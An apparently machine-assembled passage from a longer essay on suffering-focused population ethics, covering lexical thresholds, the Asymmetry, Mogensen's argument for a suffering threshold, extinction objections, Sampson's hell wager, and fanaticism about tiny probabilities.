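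The hardest case for Bergman was a choice between two futures. The first contains seventy years of suffering above the threshold, followed by a trillion happy human lives and a trillion happy pig lives. The second contains one hour less of that suffering, but all the humans and pigs live in misery just below the threshold. Strict priority favours the second future, which is very hard to accept. Bergman hoped some theory might favour the first without allowing seventy years of torture to be traded for bliss. He later conceded that if slight changes in the cause of a pain make only slight differences to how it feels, his claim that some suffering cannot be offset is more or less disproved. He had moved some way towards thinking the claim false, but he wasn't sure this condition held.

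Knutsson's reply to Ord contains the kind of theory Bergman was looking for. Suppose the value of happiness levels off and never exceeds a million units, while suffering adds up without limit. Happiness could then offset 500,000 units of suffering but not two million. If seventy years of torture came to two million units, the ideal being would refuse the trade. It would also choose the happy humans and pigs, since the misery of trillions of lives would add up to far more than an hour of torture. This view is compatible with all ninety steps and with continuity. For example, a gamble between the greatest possible happiness and the seventy years of torture would be as good as an empty world if the chance of torture were one in three.

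The cap would require Bergman to give up, at least for happiness, his assumption that twice as much of the same experience always counts twice as much. It would also make enough mild suffering impossible to offset, because two million units of headaches are as bad as two million units of torture. The galaxies of wonderful lives that Rozas imagined, each with a few minutes of very mild discomfort, would be worse than nothing.

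## Comparing futures that contain both happy and tormented lives

Althaus and Gloor imagine a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals and 10²⁵ unhappy ones, or one unhappy individual for every ten billion happy ones. Almost everyone would agree that the event that creates the unhappy individuals is bad, since it benefits nobody. It is much less clear whether a future that includes this event is still better than an empty universe, and how much would be worth giving up to prevent the event.

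Suppose each happy life is worth +1 and each unhappy life −1. For a total utilitarian, the future is then worth almost exactly 10³⁵, and it stays better than nothing unless one unhappy life is as bad as ten billion happy lives are good. Extinction would reduce the future's value by about 10³⁵, whereas the event would reduce it by 10²⁵. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in ten billion would therefore be worth as much as preventing the event for certain. If each unhappy life were a thousand times as bad as a happy one is good, the risk of extinction would have to fall by one in ten million to match. Either way, the example gives a total utilitarian little reason to put suffering catastrophes first.

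On a lexical view with a threshold, a future is worse than an empty universe if even one unhappy life in it contains suffering above the threshold, whatever the ratio of happy to unhappy lives. The Asymmetry seems to imply the same conclusion for a different reason, which is that only the unhappy lives count when nobody exists yet.

### The Asymmetry and what it implies

The Asymmetry fits how many people think about having children. A couple who decide against having a happy child seem to wrong nobody, but if they knew the child's life would be agony, they would have a strong reason not to have it. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's 1973 remark that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people.

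One explanation is that an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for somebody, and nobody misses out when a happy person never exists. But nobody benefits when a miserable person never exists either, so a defender has to explain why misery is different. In *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, Nebel appeals to conditional goods, which are good for someone only if some condition holds. Water is good for a thirsty person, but that is no reason to make people thirsty. Happiness might likewise be good for people who exist without being a reason to create them, while agony is bad for anyone who has to live through it.

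Calling the creation of a happy child "neutral" has to mean that it is neither better than, worse than, nor exactly as good as having no child. Suppose the child's life would be worth 50, or 80 if the mother took a vitamin during pregnancy. If creating either life were exactly as good as having no child, the two lives would be equally good, but the life worth 80 is plainly better.

This changes what the Asymmetry implies about Althaus and Gloor's future. Imagine an alternative with no unhappy individuals, in which all 10³⁵ happy ones are slightly less happy. It contains only happy lives, so under the Asymmetry it is neither better nor worse than an empty universe. If the original future is better than this alternative, because the extra happiness of 10³⁵ individuals outweighs the suffering, then the original can't be worse than an empty universe. Otherwise the alternative would be worse than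 an empty universe too. Someone who accepts the Asymmetry can therefore call the original future worse than nothing only if they deny that the extra happiness outweighs the suffering or give up transitivity. Caviola and colleagues note that some philosophers think the Asymmetry should lead us to favour human extinction and that others dispute this. On this reading, the Asymmetry alone is not enough to support favouring extinction.

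### Three repugnant conclusions

Adding up welfare also has awkward results. In 1984, Derek Parfit described one he called the Repugnant Conclusion. For any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, a total utilitarian must prefer some much larger population whose members have lives barely worth living. Two related conclusions involve torture. The table shows all three with small populations, on a scale where +100 is a wonderful life, −100 is a life of torture, and +1 and −1 are just above and just below the point where a life is worth living.

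| Conclusion | World that total utilitarians reject | World that they prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Repugnant | 10 lives at +100 (total 1,000) | 2,000 lives at +1 (total 2,000) |
| Very Repugnant | 10 lives at +100 (total 1,000) | 10 lives at −100 and 3,000 at +1 (total 2,000) |
| Reverse Repugnant | 2,000 lives at −1 (total −2,000) | 10 lives at −100 (total −1,000) |

Giving suffering extra weight doesn't remove the Very Repugnant Conclusion. With equal weights, it takes more than 2,000 barely good lives to make up for losing the ten wonderful lives and adding the ten tortured ones. If suffering counts three times as much, it takes more than 4,000, and if it counts a thousand times as much, just over a million. Lexical priority for preventing torture avoids both conclusions that involve torture. Ranking worlds by their average welfare avoids all three, but it has a result that is at least as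 strange. If ten people live at −100 and an eleventh arrives at −90, the average rises to about −99, so this ranking counts the extra miserable life as an improvement.

### From slightly bad lives to a threshold

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, uses the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion to argue for a threshold. Bergman's case rested on whether an ideal being would accept torture in exchange for bliss, but Mogensen compares only populations, and he measures each person's welfare over a whole life. His argument, which the *Journal of Philosophy* published in 2024, has five premises:

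1. Completeness: of any two populations, one is better or they are equally good.
2. Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
3. Separability: adding the same people to both populations doesn't change which is better.
4. Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of slightly bad lives, meaning lives that are almost but not quite worth living.
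5. However many good lives we add to a world, adding enough slightly bad lives along with them makes the world worse than it was.

The conclusion is that some lives are so bad that adding even one makes a world worse, no matter how many good lives come with it.

Suppose ten tortured lives are worse than any number of slightly bad ones. Then one tortured life must be, too. Otherwise, it would be at least as good as some number of slightly bad lives, say a thousand. Replacing the ten tortured lives one at a time, each with a thousand slightly bad lives, would then never improve the outcome. So ten tortured lives would be at least as good as ten thousand slightly bad ones, which contradicts what we supposed.

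By the fifth premise, adding a trillion blissful lives to a world would make it worse if enough slightly bad lives, perhaps a trillion trillion, were added with them. One tortured life is worse than that many slightly bad ones, so adding the blissful lives with one tortured life must also make the world worse. The same reasoning applies to 10³⁵ blissful lives.

It also poses a problem for the gradual threshold that Vinding illustrated with torture and stubbed toes. If one second of torture for one person is no worse than a thousand stubbed toes, then one second of torture for each of three people is no worse than three thousand stubbed toes.

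### What it costs to resist the argument

Few critics will want to give up transitivity, and Mogensen says he can't take the idea of giving it up seriously. Parfit pointed out that without separability, a couple's decision about whether to have a child could depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. The view Knutsson describes in his reply to Ord has this drawback. It caps the value of happiness, so once enough happy people have lived, another happy life adds almost nothing.

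Completeness is the assumption that, of any two populations, either one is better or they are equally good. It is easier to give up, because some populations may not be comparable in this way. But the argument uses completeness only to get from several tortured lives to one. Without it, there is still some number of tortured lives that no amount of happiness can outweigh. Mogensen suggests ten billion as a reasonable figure and cites an estimate that we should expect 10²⁸ future people. To keep the expected number of tortured lives below ten billion, each person's chance of living one would have to be less than one in a billion billion.

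Total utilitarians reject the fourth premise and accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, which says that ten billion lives of unbroken agony would be better than some vast number of lives that are almost worth living. Mogensen notes that the population theorists Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson see nothing repugnant in this conclusion. Anyone convinced by the ninety-step argument from one torment to a vast number of mild pains has already accepted something very similar.

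A critic might try to avoid both options by saying that neither population is better than the other. Mogensen shows that this doesn't help much, because it still implies that if the future will contain enough tortured lives, the sudden end of all sentient life would not make things worse, however many blissful lives it prevented.

The remaining option is to reject the fifth premise and say that some lives are so good that no number of slightly bad ones can outweigh them. Lexical total utilitarianism does this by giving each life two scores, one for what is deeply important, such as autonomy and meaning, and one for trivial pleasures and pains. The deep score is compared first, as in Bergman's pairs of numbers. If a wonderful life scores (1, 0), a slightly bad one (0, −1) and a tortured one (−1, 0), then one wonderful life and a billion slightly bad ones total (1, −1,000,000,000), which is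 better than an empty world's (0, 0). Two wonderful lives and one tortured one total (1, 0), which is also better than an empty world. This view avoids all three repugnant conclusions and still lets good lives outweigh torture.

Rejecting the fifth premise in favour of the two scores has a drawback when slightly bad lives are very numerous. Mogensen cites estimates of 10,000 trillion ants and hundreds of trillions of bristlemouth, a small deep-sea fish. A cod may produce a million young or more, nearly all of which soon die. If lives like these are slightly worse than nothing, the fifth premise implies that enough of them would outweigh all human happiness. On the two-score view, no number of them could outweigh even one wonderful life. That view also needs a line between the deep and the trivial, and a life just past that line would be worse than any number of lives just short of it. Critics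 of a threshold for suffering object to the same kind of break.

Someone who thinks happiness can outweigh torture must accept a claim that is hard to believe, but can choose which one. I would not put much confidence in a threshold that depends on two premises so easy to doubt.

### If the conclusion is right

Mogensen doesn't endorse the threshold either. He thinks its most serious problem is that it seems to make extinction desirable, since someone in the future is almost certain to have a life below the threshold. A defender could set the threshold at suffering so appalling that nobody could be sure such a life would ever occur. They could also point out that a ranking of outcomes doesn't settle what anyone ought to do.

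Mogensen also doubts that people already believe in such a threshold. Its supporters often cite Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", in which a city's happiness depends on keeping one child locked up in misery. Some citizens leave when they find out, and many readers sympathise with them. Since leaving does the child no good, Mogensen thinks these readers object to how the city uses her. When he imagines instead that the child lives in a distant country, and that rescuing her would happen to destroy Omelas, he no longer feels that the city's happiness is too little to justify leaving her there.

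In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"*, Vinding answers that the child's misery, though horrific, is far milder than the worst suffering, so the story can't test a threshold set above that misery. He would also rather ask whether to create Omelas and the child together from nothing. People may refuse to destroy the city because they think destruction is bad, even if they don't think its happiness outweighs the child's suffering.

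Vinding also denies that the threshold makes extinction desirable, because it only compares tortured lives with good ones and leaves open how bad other things are. Someone could hold that murder, or frustrating people's wish to live, is comparable to torture, and so condemn killing everyone while seeing nothing terrible in a world where people freely stopped having children. This argument works better when the numbers are small. If killing eight billion people prevented 10²⁵ lives of torture, someone who added up both kinds of harm would condemn the killing only if they thought each death was more than a million billion times as bad as a tortured life. An absolute rule against killing would be a more reliable reason to condemn it.

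### Preferring a lifeless world

The extinction objection is older than Mogensen's argument. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, traces it to Ingemar Hedenius and R. N. Smart. Hedenius raised it in 1955 against his own view that some evils are too great for any good to outweigh. Smart published a version in English in 1958, directed at negative utilitarianism, the view that we should simply minimise suffering. That view implies that it would be right to kill everyone painlessly if that left the least suffering.

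*Introduction to suffering-focused ethics* (Knutsson and Vinding, 2024) quotes an example from Thomas Hurka that involves no killing. We can create either nothing or a world where billions of people are ecstatically happy and one has a brief toothache. If only suffering counts, we should create nothing, which Hurka calls absurd. Someone who gives suffering three times the weight of happiness would create the world, and so would someone who gives suffering strict priority only above a threshold well beyond a toothache. But if we replace the toothache with a life of torture, strict priority for suffering again favours creating nothing.

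Knutsson and Vinding accept this result. They see nothing wrong with an empty universe, and they point out that a tortured victim could object to the happy world, whereas an empty universe contains nobody who could object. This is a reasonable argument about creating a world from nothing, but it is less convincing once a world exists, because billions of people could then object to being killed.

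In *Against Negative Utilitarianism*, Johan Gustafsson concedes that many familiar objections to negative utilitarianism also apply to total utilitarianism, so he looks for one that doesn't. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson’s “Against Negative Utilitarianism”* quotes his main case, which compares two outcomes where the same people live for the same time, so neither involves extinction. In one outcome, everyone has a century of pure bliss followed by a pinprick. In the other, one person is tortured for a century and everyone else feels neither pleasure nor pain. If only total pain counts and a century of torture is as bad as a trillion pinpricks, the outcome with the torture is better whenever there are more than a trillion people.

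That choice seems very hard to defend. But the case doesn't affect a threshold view on which no number of pinpricks is as bad as torture, or a moderate exchange rate, which would count the bliss. Gustafsson has a separate case against threshold views, similar to the choice that troubled Bergman. In one outcome, everyone gets a century of bliss, and then one person briefly feels the mildest pain that counts as severe. In the other, everyone gets a century of pain just short of severe.

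Vinding answers with a case against total utilitarianism in which one person is tortured for a century, while everyone else has fifty years of torture, fifty years of equally intense pleasure, and then one more tiny pleasure. With enough people, a total utilitarian must prefer this to a century in which nobody feels anything. The result is horrible, but Gustafsson's reply to a similar case has some force here. If the pleasure really were as intense as the torture, everyone except the first person would be slightly better off, and we may recoil because we can't imagine pleasure that intense. Vinding thinks this assumes what total utilitarians have to prove. The two cases are not quite parallel, though, because almost anyone would much rather have the century of bliss in Gustafsson's case, while total utilitarians themselves would say that most people in Vinding's case gain only a tiny pleasure.

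### Whether anyone should act on the preference

Total utilitarianism also faces a version of the killing objection. Dale Jamieson wrote in 1984 that many philosophers rejected total utilitarianism partly because it seemed to allow killing everyone painlessly and replacing them with equally happy people. Knutsson adds that even in a paradise with no suffering, it would require killing everyone if slightly happier beings would take their place. BLTC Research, which promotes using biotechnology to abolish suffering, imagines a world whose pleasures and pains balance exactly. One more pinprick would then make it right for a total utilitarian to end that world.

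Knutsson finds killing to increase happiness more objectionable than killing to prevent suffering, which people already accept when they put down a badly injured animal. He is right that total utilitarians can't object to the violence when their own theory sometimes requires it. But someone who rejects both theories can object to the violence in both. The comparison also doesn't answer objections to a peaceful extinction, such as one where people stop having children. A total utilitarian can consistently regard that as an enormous loss, and many other people would agree.

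Knutsson leaves open whether killing everyone would reduce suffering in practice. Doing so would stop humanity from multiplying suffering by colonising space. But if only humans died, wild animals would go on suffering and nobody would be left to help them. If all sentient life on Earth died, new sentient life could evolve. Nuclear weapons and engineered diseases would probably fail to kill everyone. An AI powerful enough to do so might then create far more suffering minds across space. People who want to reduce suffering also need the cooperation of others, nearly all of whom want humanity to survive.

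Several of these points are good reasons against killing everyone, but they depend on the facts. Knutsson admits that a utilitarian can't escape the objection by adopting a strict habit of never killing, because the theory would still imply that killing everyone is right in some circumstances. Respect for other people's aims is a firmer reason if it means that we have no right to end their lives, rather than that we would lose their help. Knutsson and Vinding point out that many suffering-focused views already include such rights or duties.

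But a right not to be killed doesn't oblige a funder to pay for preventing extinction. Someone who gives suffering lexical priority could refuse to harm anybody and still turn down every proposal that would only help humanity survive. Cooperation gives them a slightly stronger reason to take survival into account. Althaus and Gloor urge people who focus on suffering to compromise with those who want humanity to have a long future in space. This could mean favouring work that reduces the risks of both extinction and extreme suffering, and avoiding anything that makes extinction more likely.

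### How ordinary people weigh happiness and suffering

Caviola and colleagues tested people's views on such questions in nine experiments with 5,776 participants. In one, 474 Americans imagined a world of a thousand people, some of whom always felt as if they were falling in love while the rest always felt as if they were being tortured. On average, participants said that about 76% of the people had to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all, or roughly three happy people for each unhappy one.

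Torture may be more intense than falling in love, so this doesn't show that people give suffering extra weight. Another experiment, with 356 participants, used a scale from −100 to +100. On average, participants required 72% of people to be happy when both happiness and suffering were extreme, and 65% when both were mild. In a third experiment, 278 participants were told that the happiness and suffering were mild and exactly equal in intensity. The average required share fell to 62%, and 37% of participants thought 50% or 51% was enough. So people on average seem to give suffering somewhat more weight, but a large minority weigh the two equally.

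The same research gives little support to the Asymmetry. On a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), 157 people rated the effect of adding one person to a world of a million people with neutral lives. They rated adding an extremely happy person 5.06 and an extremely unhappy one 3.08, which are about equally far from the midpoint of 4. Another 369 people gave similarly balanced answers about an empty world and about one with ten billion inhabitants.

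Answers to questions about whole civilisations were less balanced. When 789 participants chose between populations of different sizes, they preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but one billion to ten billion. When everyone was unhappy, they preferred the smaller population in every comparison, and more strongly as the numbers grew. Vinding infers in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* that most people would rather prevent a vast miserable population than create a vast happy one. That may be true, but some participants worried about overcrowding even though the instructions ruled it out. The median ideal size for a civilisation of unhappy people was also 100 rather than zero, which suggests that many participants were considering something other than welfare.

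In other experiments, participants even preferred adding suffering people to a miserable world if this raised average welfare, though they gave more weight to total welfare when prompted to reflect. Reinstein, summarizing two expert evaluations of the research, calls it a strong start that needs further work before anyone can be confident about what people think.

The ratio also depends heavily on the question asked. Vinding reports a pilot study in which Caviola and colleagues asked 172 people how many happy people a new world would need for each unhappy one before they would press a button to create it. The average answer was about a hundred. Perhaps people demand more when they would be responsible for the result. Althaus and Gloor's future would still exceed that ratio by a factor of a hundred million. But we can learn little from an average about people for whom no ratio would be enough.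 In a survey of 99 people that Vinding also cites, about 45% said they would not accept one minute of extreme suffering for any number of extra happy years.

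## Handling infinite stakes and very small probabilities

So far we have mostly compared futures as if we knew what each would contain. But a funder can only make some futures slightly more likely than others. Expected value is the usual way to compare such choices. It works well for ordinary stakes but gives strange results when the stakes are infinite, or so large that a one-in-a-trillion chance of them seems to outweigh everything else.

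### Sampson's dilemma

Suppose a third team applies to the funder choosing between work on extinction and work on suffering catastrophes. This team wants to send out missionaries, because trillions of people may go to hell for rejecting the true religion. Sampson argues in *Effective Altruism, Disaster Prevention, and the Possibility of Hell* that longtermists have no consistent reason to turn the team down.

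Sampson argues that human extinction would be finitely bad, since only finitely many people could live before the universe runs down, whereas the harm done by an eternal hell would either be infinite or grow forever. Even without appealing to infinities, he considers eternal hell for trillions worse than a nuclear war that kills everyone. If hell is also about as probable as the disasters longtermists already try to prevent, it should take priority over them. Longtermists must then either fund its prevention or ignore it along with every other risk whose reduction has a similar or lower expected value, which Sampson thinks would be most or all of them.

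The probability of hell doesn't have to be high for the risk to matter. Sampson uses estimates that put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about one in a thousand from nuclear war and one in a million from an asteroid or comet. About 57% of people are Christians or Muslims, and millions have reported religious experiences. In a 2020 survey, 18.83% of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards theism. If a third of those believe in hell, then about 6% of a highly educated and sceptical profession believes in it. Nearly 78% of specialists in the philosophy of religion were theists. Sampson adds the standard arguments for God's existence, and asks what could make anyone nearly certain that every religion with a hell is false.

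Most of this evidence counts believers, which doesn't easily translate into a probability that the belief is true. One reader of Sampson's summary pointed out that philosophers can be sceptical on average without the 6% being especially sceptical. The figure of a third is a guess, and many specialists may have entered the field because they already believed. Arguments for God are not arguments for hell, which many believers reject as unjust. Critics can also explain belief in hell without assuming it is true, since the threat of hell is a good way to control people.

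These are reasons to go far below 6%. But to rate hell less probable than the asteroid, a person has to be more than 99.9999% sure that hell doesn't exist, and few people have a record on philosophical questions good enough to justify that confidence.

Some familiar objections to Pascal's wager do not apply to Sampson's argument. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that we should believe in God because belief requires a finite sacrifice and might bring an infinite reward. Critics answer that nobody can believe at will, or that God would not reward belief adopted for the sake of the reward. These objections concern belief, but Sampson asks longtermists only to spend money. The objection that a good God would send nobody to hell works only if one is certain of it. Sampson adds that if the damned cease to exist instead, each of them still loses an infinite good.

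### Rival religions, real and invented

Missionaries for the wrong religion might send people to hell. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 3% chance that all non-Christians go to hell and a 2% chance that all non-Muslims do. An atheist then has a 5% risk of hell, and converting to Christianity would cut it to 2%. A Muslim's risk would fall only from 3% to 2%, and if the two religions were equally probable, it wouldn't fall at all. The chance that a rival religion is true therefore weakens the case for missionary work, but it cancels the benefit only for some converts. The benefit could disappear for the others too if there might also be a God who punishes converts more harshly than unbelievers.

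Sampson replies to the problem of many gods by comparing two lottery tickets. One gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of infinite bliss and the other a 1 in 3 chance. Both have infinite expected value, but nobody would be indifferent between them, so when the stakes are equal we should choose the more probable option. He then recommends dividing resources among religions in proportion to their probabilities, but that doesn't follow. On the figures above, converting a hundred atheists to Christianity would save three of them on average, while converting fifty to each religion would save 2.5.

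The 3% and the 2% are also the weakest part of the calculation. Nobody has a reliable way to determine which religion is true, and a funder who doesn't know which of the two probabilities is larger can't tell whether converting a Muslim does good or harm. One of Sampson's critics concludes that the problem would be intractable even if hell were fairly likely.

Another reader invented a religion in which infinitely many people go to hell for each person condemned, all of them able to feel more pain than any human. If any probability above zero is enough, this religion should outrank Christianity and Islam, though hardly anyone would take it seriously. Sampson could answer that real religions have arguments and testimony behind them and the invented one doesn't. That makes the invented one less probable, but we can't use a rule for equal stakes to work out how improbable it must be before its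 higher stakes stop mattering.

### Why infinite stakes defeat expected value

If a disaster has a 6% chance of tormenting a billion people, the expected number of victims is 60 million, and halving the chance reduces it to 30 million. But if hell is an infinite loss, the expected loss is infinite whether the chance of hell is 6% or 3%. The calculation therefore gives no reason to prefer a programme that halves the chance of hell to one that does nothing. It also can't rank funding missionaries above funding asteroid research, because some chance of hell remains whatever the funder does. Taken literally, infinite stakes give every option the same priority, including preventing hell.

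Sampson's rule about equal stakes fixes this problem. We can reach the same result without adding up an eternity by counting only the first *N* years of hell. For one person, a 6% chance of hell means 0.06*N* expected years of torment, and a 3% chance means 0.03*N*, so the lower chance is better for every *N*.

The trouble is that any reduction in the chance of hell then outranks any finite benefit. Cutting one person's risk by one in a trillion prevents *N*/10¹² expected years of torment, which exceeds any given finite number if *N* is large enough. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call this kind of attitude infinity obsession. They imagine that our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that no infinite good is possible. If these descendants were obsessed with infinity, they would spend nearly everything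 on searching for an infinite good instead of creating a utopia, and would keep searching as long as any doubt remained.

The obsession with infinite stakes could also leave us with no idea what to do. Preventing extinction, for example, would give people more time to find the true religion, but it would also mean more births and perhaps more damnations. Beckstead and Thomas consider a helpful assumption, that whatever makes humanity flourish in the long run is also the best way to pursue infinite goods, because a flourishing civilisation would be best placed to achieve them. This is much less comforting for someone worried about infinite suffering, since a civilisation able to create endless bliss could presumably create endless torment too.

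A suffering catastrophe avoids these problems if the machines eventually run out of energy, because its stakes are then finite and halving its probability halves the expected loss. But that limit depends on physics we could be wrong about. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) discusses Freeman Dyson's idea that a computer could run forever on a finite amount of energy by hibernating from time to time, if the universe had a particular structure, which ours appears to lack. Anyone who weighs evidence in the ordinary way can therefore set the idea aside, but someone who lets the slightest chance of an infinite loss outweigh everything else cannot.

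An expected loss can be infinite even if every possible outcome is finite. Suppose a torment has a 1/2 chance of lasting two years, a 1/4 chance of lasting four, a 1/8 chance of lasting eight, and so on. Each possibility adds one year to the expected length, so the total is infinite, although the torment is certain to end. Philosophers call this a St Petersburg gamble. A fixed limit on energy would limit how long the torment could last, which would make its expected length finite. If the limit were 2⁴⁰ years, or about a trillion, the expected length would be only about forty years.

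### Fanaticism about finite stakes

Large finite stakes also cause problems. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for 100 dollars and promises to repay an enormous sum tomorrow. However little you trust him, he can name a sum that makes the expected return greater than 100 dollars, unless the probability you assign to repayment falls as fast as the promised sum grows.

A fanatic, in Wilkinson's sense, accepts that for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, some finite benefit is so large that getting it with that probability is better than the certain benefit. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, also states a version for disasters, in which for every bad outcome, some disaster is so extreme that even a tiny chance of it is worse than that outcome.

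Beckstead and Thomas show how hard this is to avoid with a story about a devil who offers a dying person longer and longer lives at slightly lower and lower odds. They note that the same paradox arises for suffering:

| Step | Years of torment | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each step multiplies the torment by ten and lowers its probability by only 0.1%, so it seems to make things worse. If every step does, and "worse than" is transitive, the last prospect is worse than the first. We should then accept a year of torment for certain to avoid a less than one in a billion trillion chance of far more torment. To reject this conclusion, we have to give up transitivity or say that at some point a tenfold increase in torment doesn't outweigh a 0.1% fall in its probability. The argument resembles the ninety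 steps from torment to mild pain, but a threshold is harder to defend here because probability runs on an exact scale with no natural line between high and low, whereas pain may have hidden breaks.

Most people would rather reject a step in the argument than accept its conclusion. Wilkinson thinks we should distrust that reaction, because people handle small chances badly. In one study, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when its false positive rate was one in a hundred as when it was one in a million. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These findings show that we tend to treat a 1% chance as nothing, but they are weaker evidence about chances of one in 10²¹, where ignoring the risk might be sensible.

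He also argues that opponents of fanaticism have to treat large and small numbers inconsistently. Suppose a one-in-a-million chance of saving lives is never better than saving a thousand people for certain, however many lives are at stake, but a one-in-a-million chance of saving some vast number is better than saving one person for certain. If we multiply both numbers of lives in the second comparison by a thousand, the result contradicts the first. An opponent can avoid the contradiction by saying that the comparison changes merely because the numbers are larger, or that a one-in-a-million chance of any benefit, however large, is no better than the certainty of the slightest one.

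Wilkinson's strongest argument concerns events that nobody can affect. Suppose someone prefers a certain benefit to a tiny chance of any jackpot, and is also unsure how much value the ancient Indus Valley civilisation contained. The certain benefit helps the world reach a given total of value only if everything else falls just short of it, whereas the jackpot, if it comes up, helps however far short everything else falls. If the uncertainty is spread widely enough, the jackpot therefore gives the better chance of reaching every total, and this person ought to switch to it. Yet they know that if they studied the Indus Valley until no uncertainty was left, they would go back to the certain benefit whatever they found.

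That does seem irrational, but the case requires such wide uncertainty that what we know about ancient civilisations may rule it out. Our uncertainty about how many inhabited planets the universe contains is a better candidate.

The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that nobody lives long enough for bets at very long odds to succeed. Wilkinson replies that the world's fate depends on countless decisions by many people, so even long shots will succeed eventually. That might be true of bets with a one-in-a-million chance, but he also considers chances of one in 10¹⁰⁰. Bets that unlikely will almost certainly never succeed unless the universe contains vastly more decision-makers than Earth ever will.

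Wilkinson concludes that it is better to accept fanaticism than to accept the consequences of rejecting it. But Beckstead and Thomas show that fanaticism about finite stakes leads to infinity obsession. If a tiny chance of a long enough torment is worse than some certain loss, the same chance of an endless torment must be worse too. Someone who prioritizes suffering catastrophes because even a minute chance of them outweighs everything else should therefore give the possibility of hell even higher priority.

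### Capping the stakes or ignoring small chances

A cap on how bad things can get would stop the sequence in the table, because near the cap ten times as much torment is hardly any worse. Suppose the badness of *n* tormented lives is *n*/(*n* + 10¹⁰), which never reaches 1. A trillion tormented lives then score about 0.9901, and 10²⁵ score almost exactly 1. A 99% chance of 10²⁵ tormented lives has an expected badness of 0.99, slightly less than that of a guaranteed trillion. Under this cap, we should therefore prefer a near-certain catastrophe with ten trillion times as many victims, and a higher cap would lead to the same problem at larger numbers.

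The cap also makes the importance of suffering here depend on how much suffering exists elsewhere, as with the toothaches on another planet. If distant planets already contain 10¹⁵ tormented lives, preventing another trillion on Earth matters about a hundred million times less than it would if those distant lives didn't exist. Beckstead and Thomas think caps on badness are especially implausible, because further years of a bad life don't seem to matter less than earlier ones.

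A cap would limit the badness of hell too, so the funder could compare it with other risks largely by probability. But it would also shrink the difference in badness between a suffering catastrophe and lesser disasters, and that difference is the main reason for putting suffering catastrophes first.

The other option is to ignore chances below some threshold, as Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in 1714. In the simplest form of this rule, what we ignore depends on how finely we divide up the possibilities. Suppose the threshold is one in 100,000 and a suffering catastrophe could happen in a thousand different ways, each with a one-in-a-million chance. We could ignore every one of them, even though their combined chance is about one in a thousand.

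Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, based on the chance that things will turn out at least this badly. It ignores an outcome only if that chance is below the threshold, so the thousand routes are counted together. But a chance just below one in 100,000 that 10²⁵ lives are tormented would matter less than a chance just above one in 100,000 that a single life is. Long shots above the threshold would also still count, and without a cap, a 1.1 in 100,000 chance of a big enough disaster would outweigh any given disaster that was certain.

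A funder would also have to decide which probability to compare with the threshold. AI might be quite likely to cause a catastrophe even though the chance that one grant prevents it is tiny. If the funder counted only the difference a single grant makes, almost no work on very large risks would pass, whether it aimed to prevent extinction or suffering. *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* finds that on some plausible views of the facts, the case for longtermism depends heavily on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs. It seems more reasonable to ask whether everyone's combined work on a problem has a substantial chance of success, because otherwise a thousand funders could each ignore a risk that they could remove together.

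People who find caps or thresholds plausible but are unsure about them may still not escape fanaticism. Suppose someone gives 99% credence to a view on which badness never exceeds a million units and 1% to a view on which it has no limit. If they average the two views, weighted by credence, the result has no limit either. Beckstead and Thomas derive a general version of this result for anyone who applies expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, to uncertainty about values. They also treat the result as a possible objection to applying the theory in this way. A person could instead follow whichever view they find most probable, but they would then ignore a rival view even if they gave it 49% credence.

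### Strict priority under risk

A lexical view lets tiny probabilities dominate decisions, as Pascal's wager does, but with finite suffering in place of infinite reward. In Bergman's pairs of numbers, the first stands for extreme suffering and the second for everything else. A one-in-a-trillion chance of one unit of extreme suffering makes the first number −0.000000000001, which is below zero, so the prospect is worse than an empty world however large the second number is. The view can at least rank remedies, because halving the chance halves the first number. But it gives the slightest reduction in the chance of extreme suffering priority over giving everyone alive a wonderful life.

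The problem arises in everyday choices as well as remote disasters. If an hour of cluster headache is above the threshold, as Bergman suggests, then extreme suffering happens every day and nearly everything we do changes its probability a little. Driving to the cinema rather than staying at home slightly raises the chance of a crash that leaves someone with terrible burns. The pleasure of the film would count only if both options had exactly the same risk of extreme suffering, which they practically never do.

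Bergman accepts that we should pursue any reduction in the probability of extreme suffering, however small. He reasons that if a blissful life is worth a one-in-ten-billion chance of a lifetime of torture, then multiplying both sides by ten billion means ten billion blissful lives are worth one lifetime of torture, and he has already rejected trades like that. Someone who ignores very small chances can reject the multiplication, but must then accept each of ten billion gambles while rejecting the combination. Bergman admits that he is inclined to round astronomically small chances to zero.

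A very high but finite exchange rate avoids this. If it takes a million hours of happiness to make up for an hour of torment, avoiding a one-in-a-trillion chance of that hour is worth giving up less than a hundredth of a second of happiness. A defender of a lexical view also has few ways to answer the missionaries. Hell would be above any threshold, so the defender would have to be certain that it doesn't exist or argue that missionary work has no predictable effect on who goes there.

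### Whether suffering catastrophes are a Pascal's mugging

The Center for Reducing Suffering argues that suffering risks differ from the mugger's promise because their probability, even if low, isn't negligible. It bases this partly on the variety of routes to catastrophe. Ten independent routes with a one-in-a-thousand chance each would give a total chance of almost one in a hundred. But many of these routes depend on the same developments, such as the settlement of space, so a single obstacle could block several of them. The same reasoning also raises the probability of hell, since several religions teach that it exists and only one has to be right.

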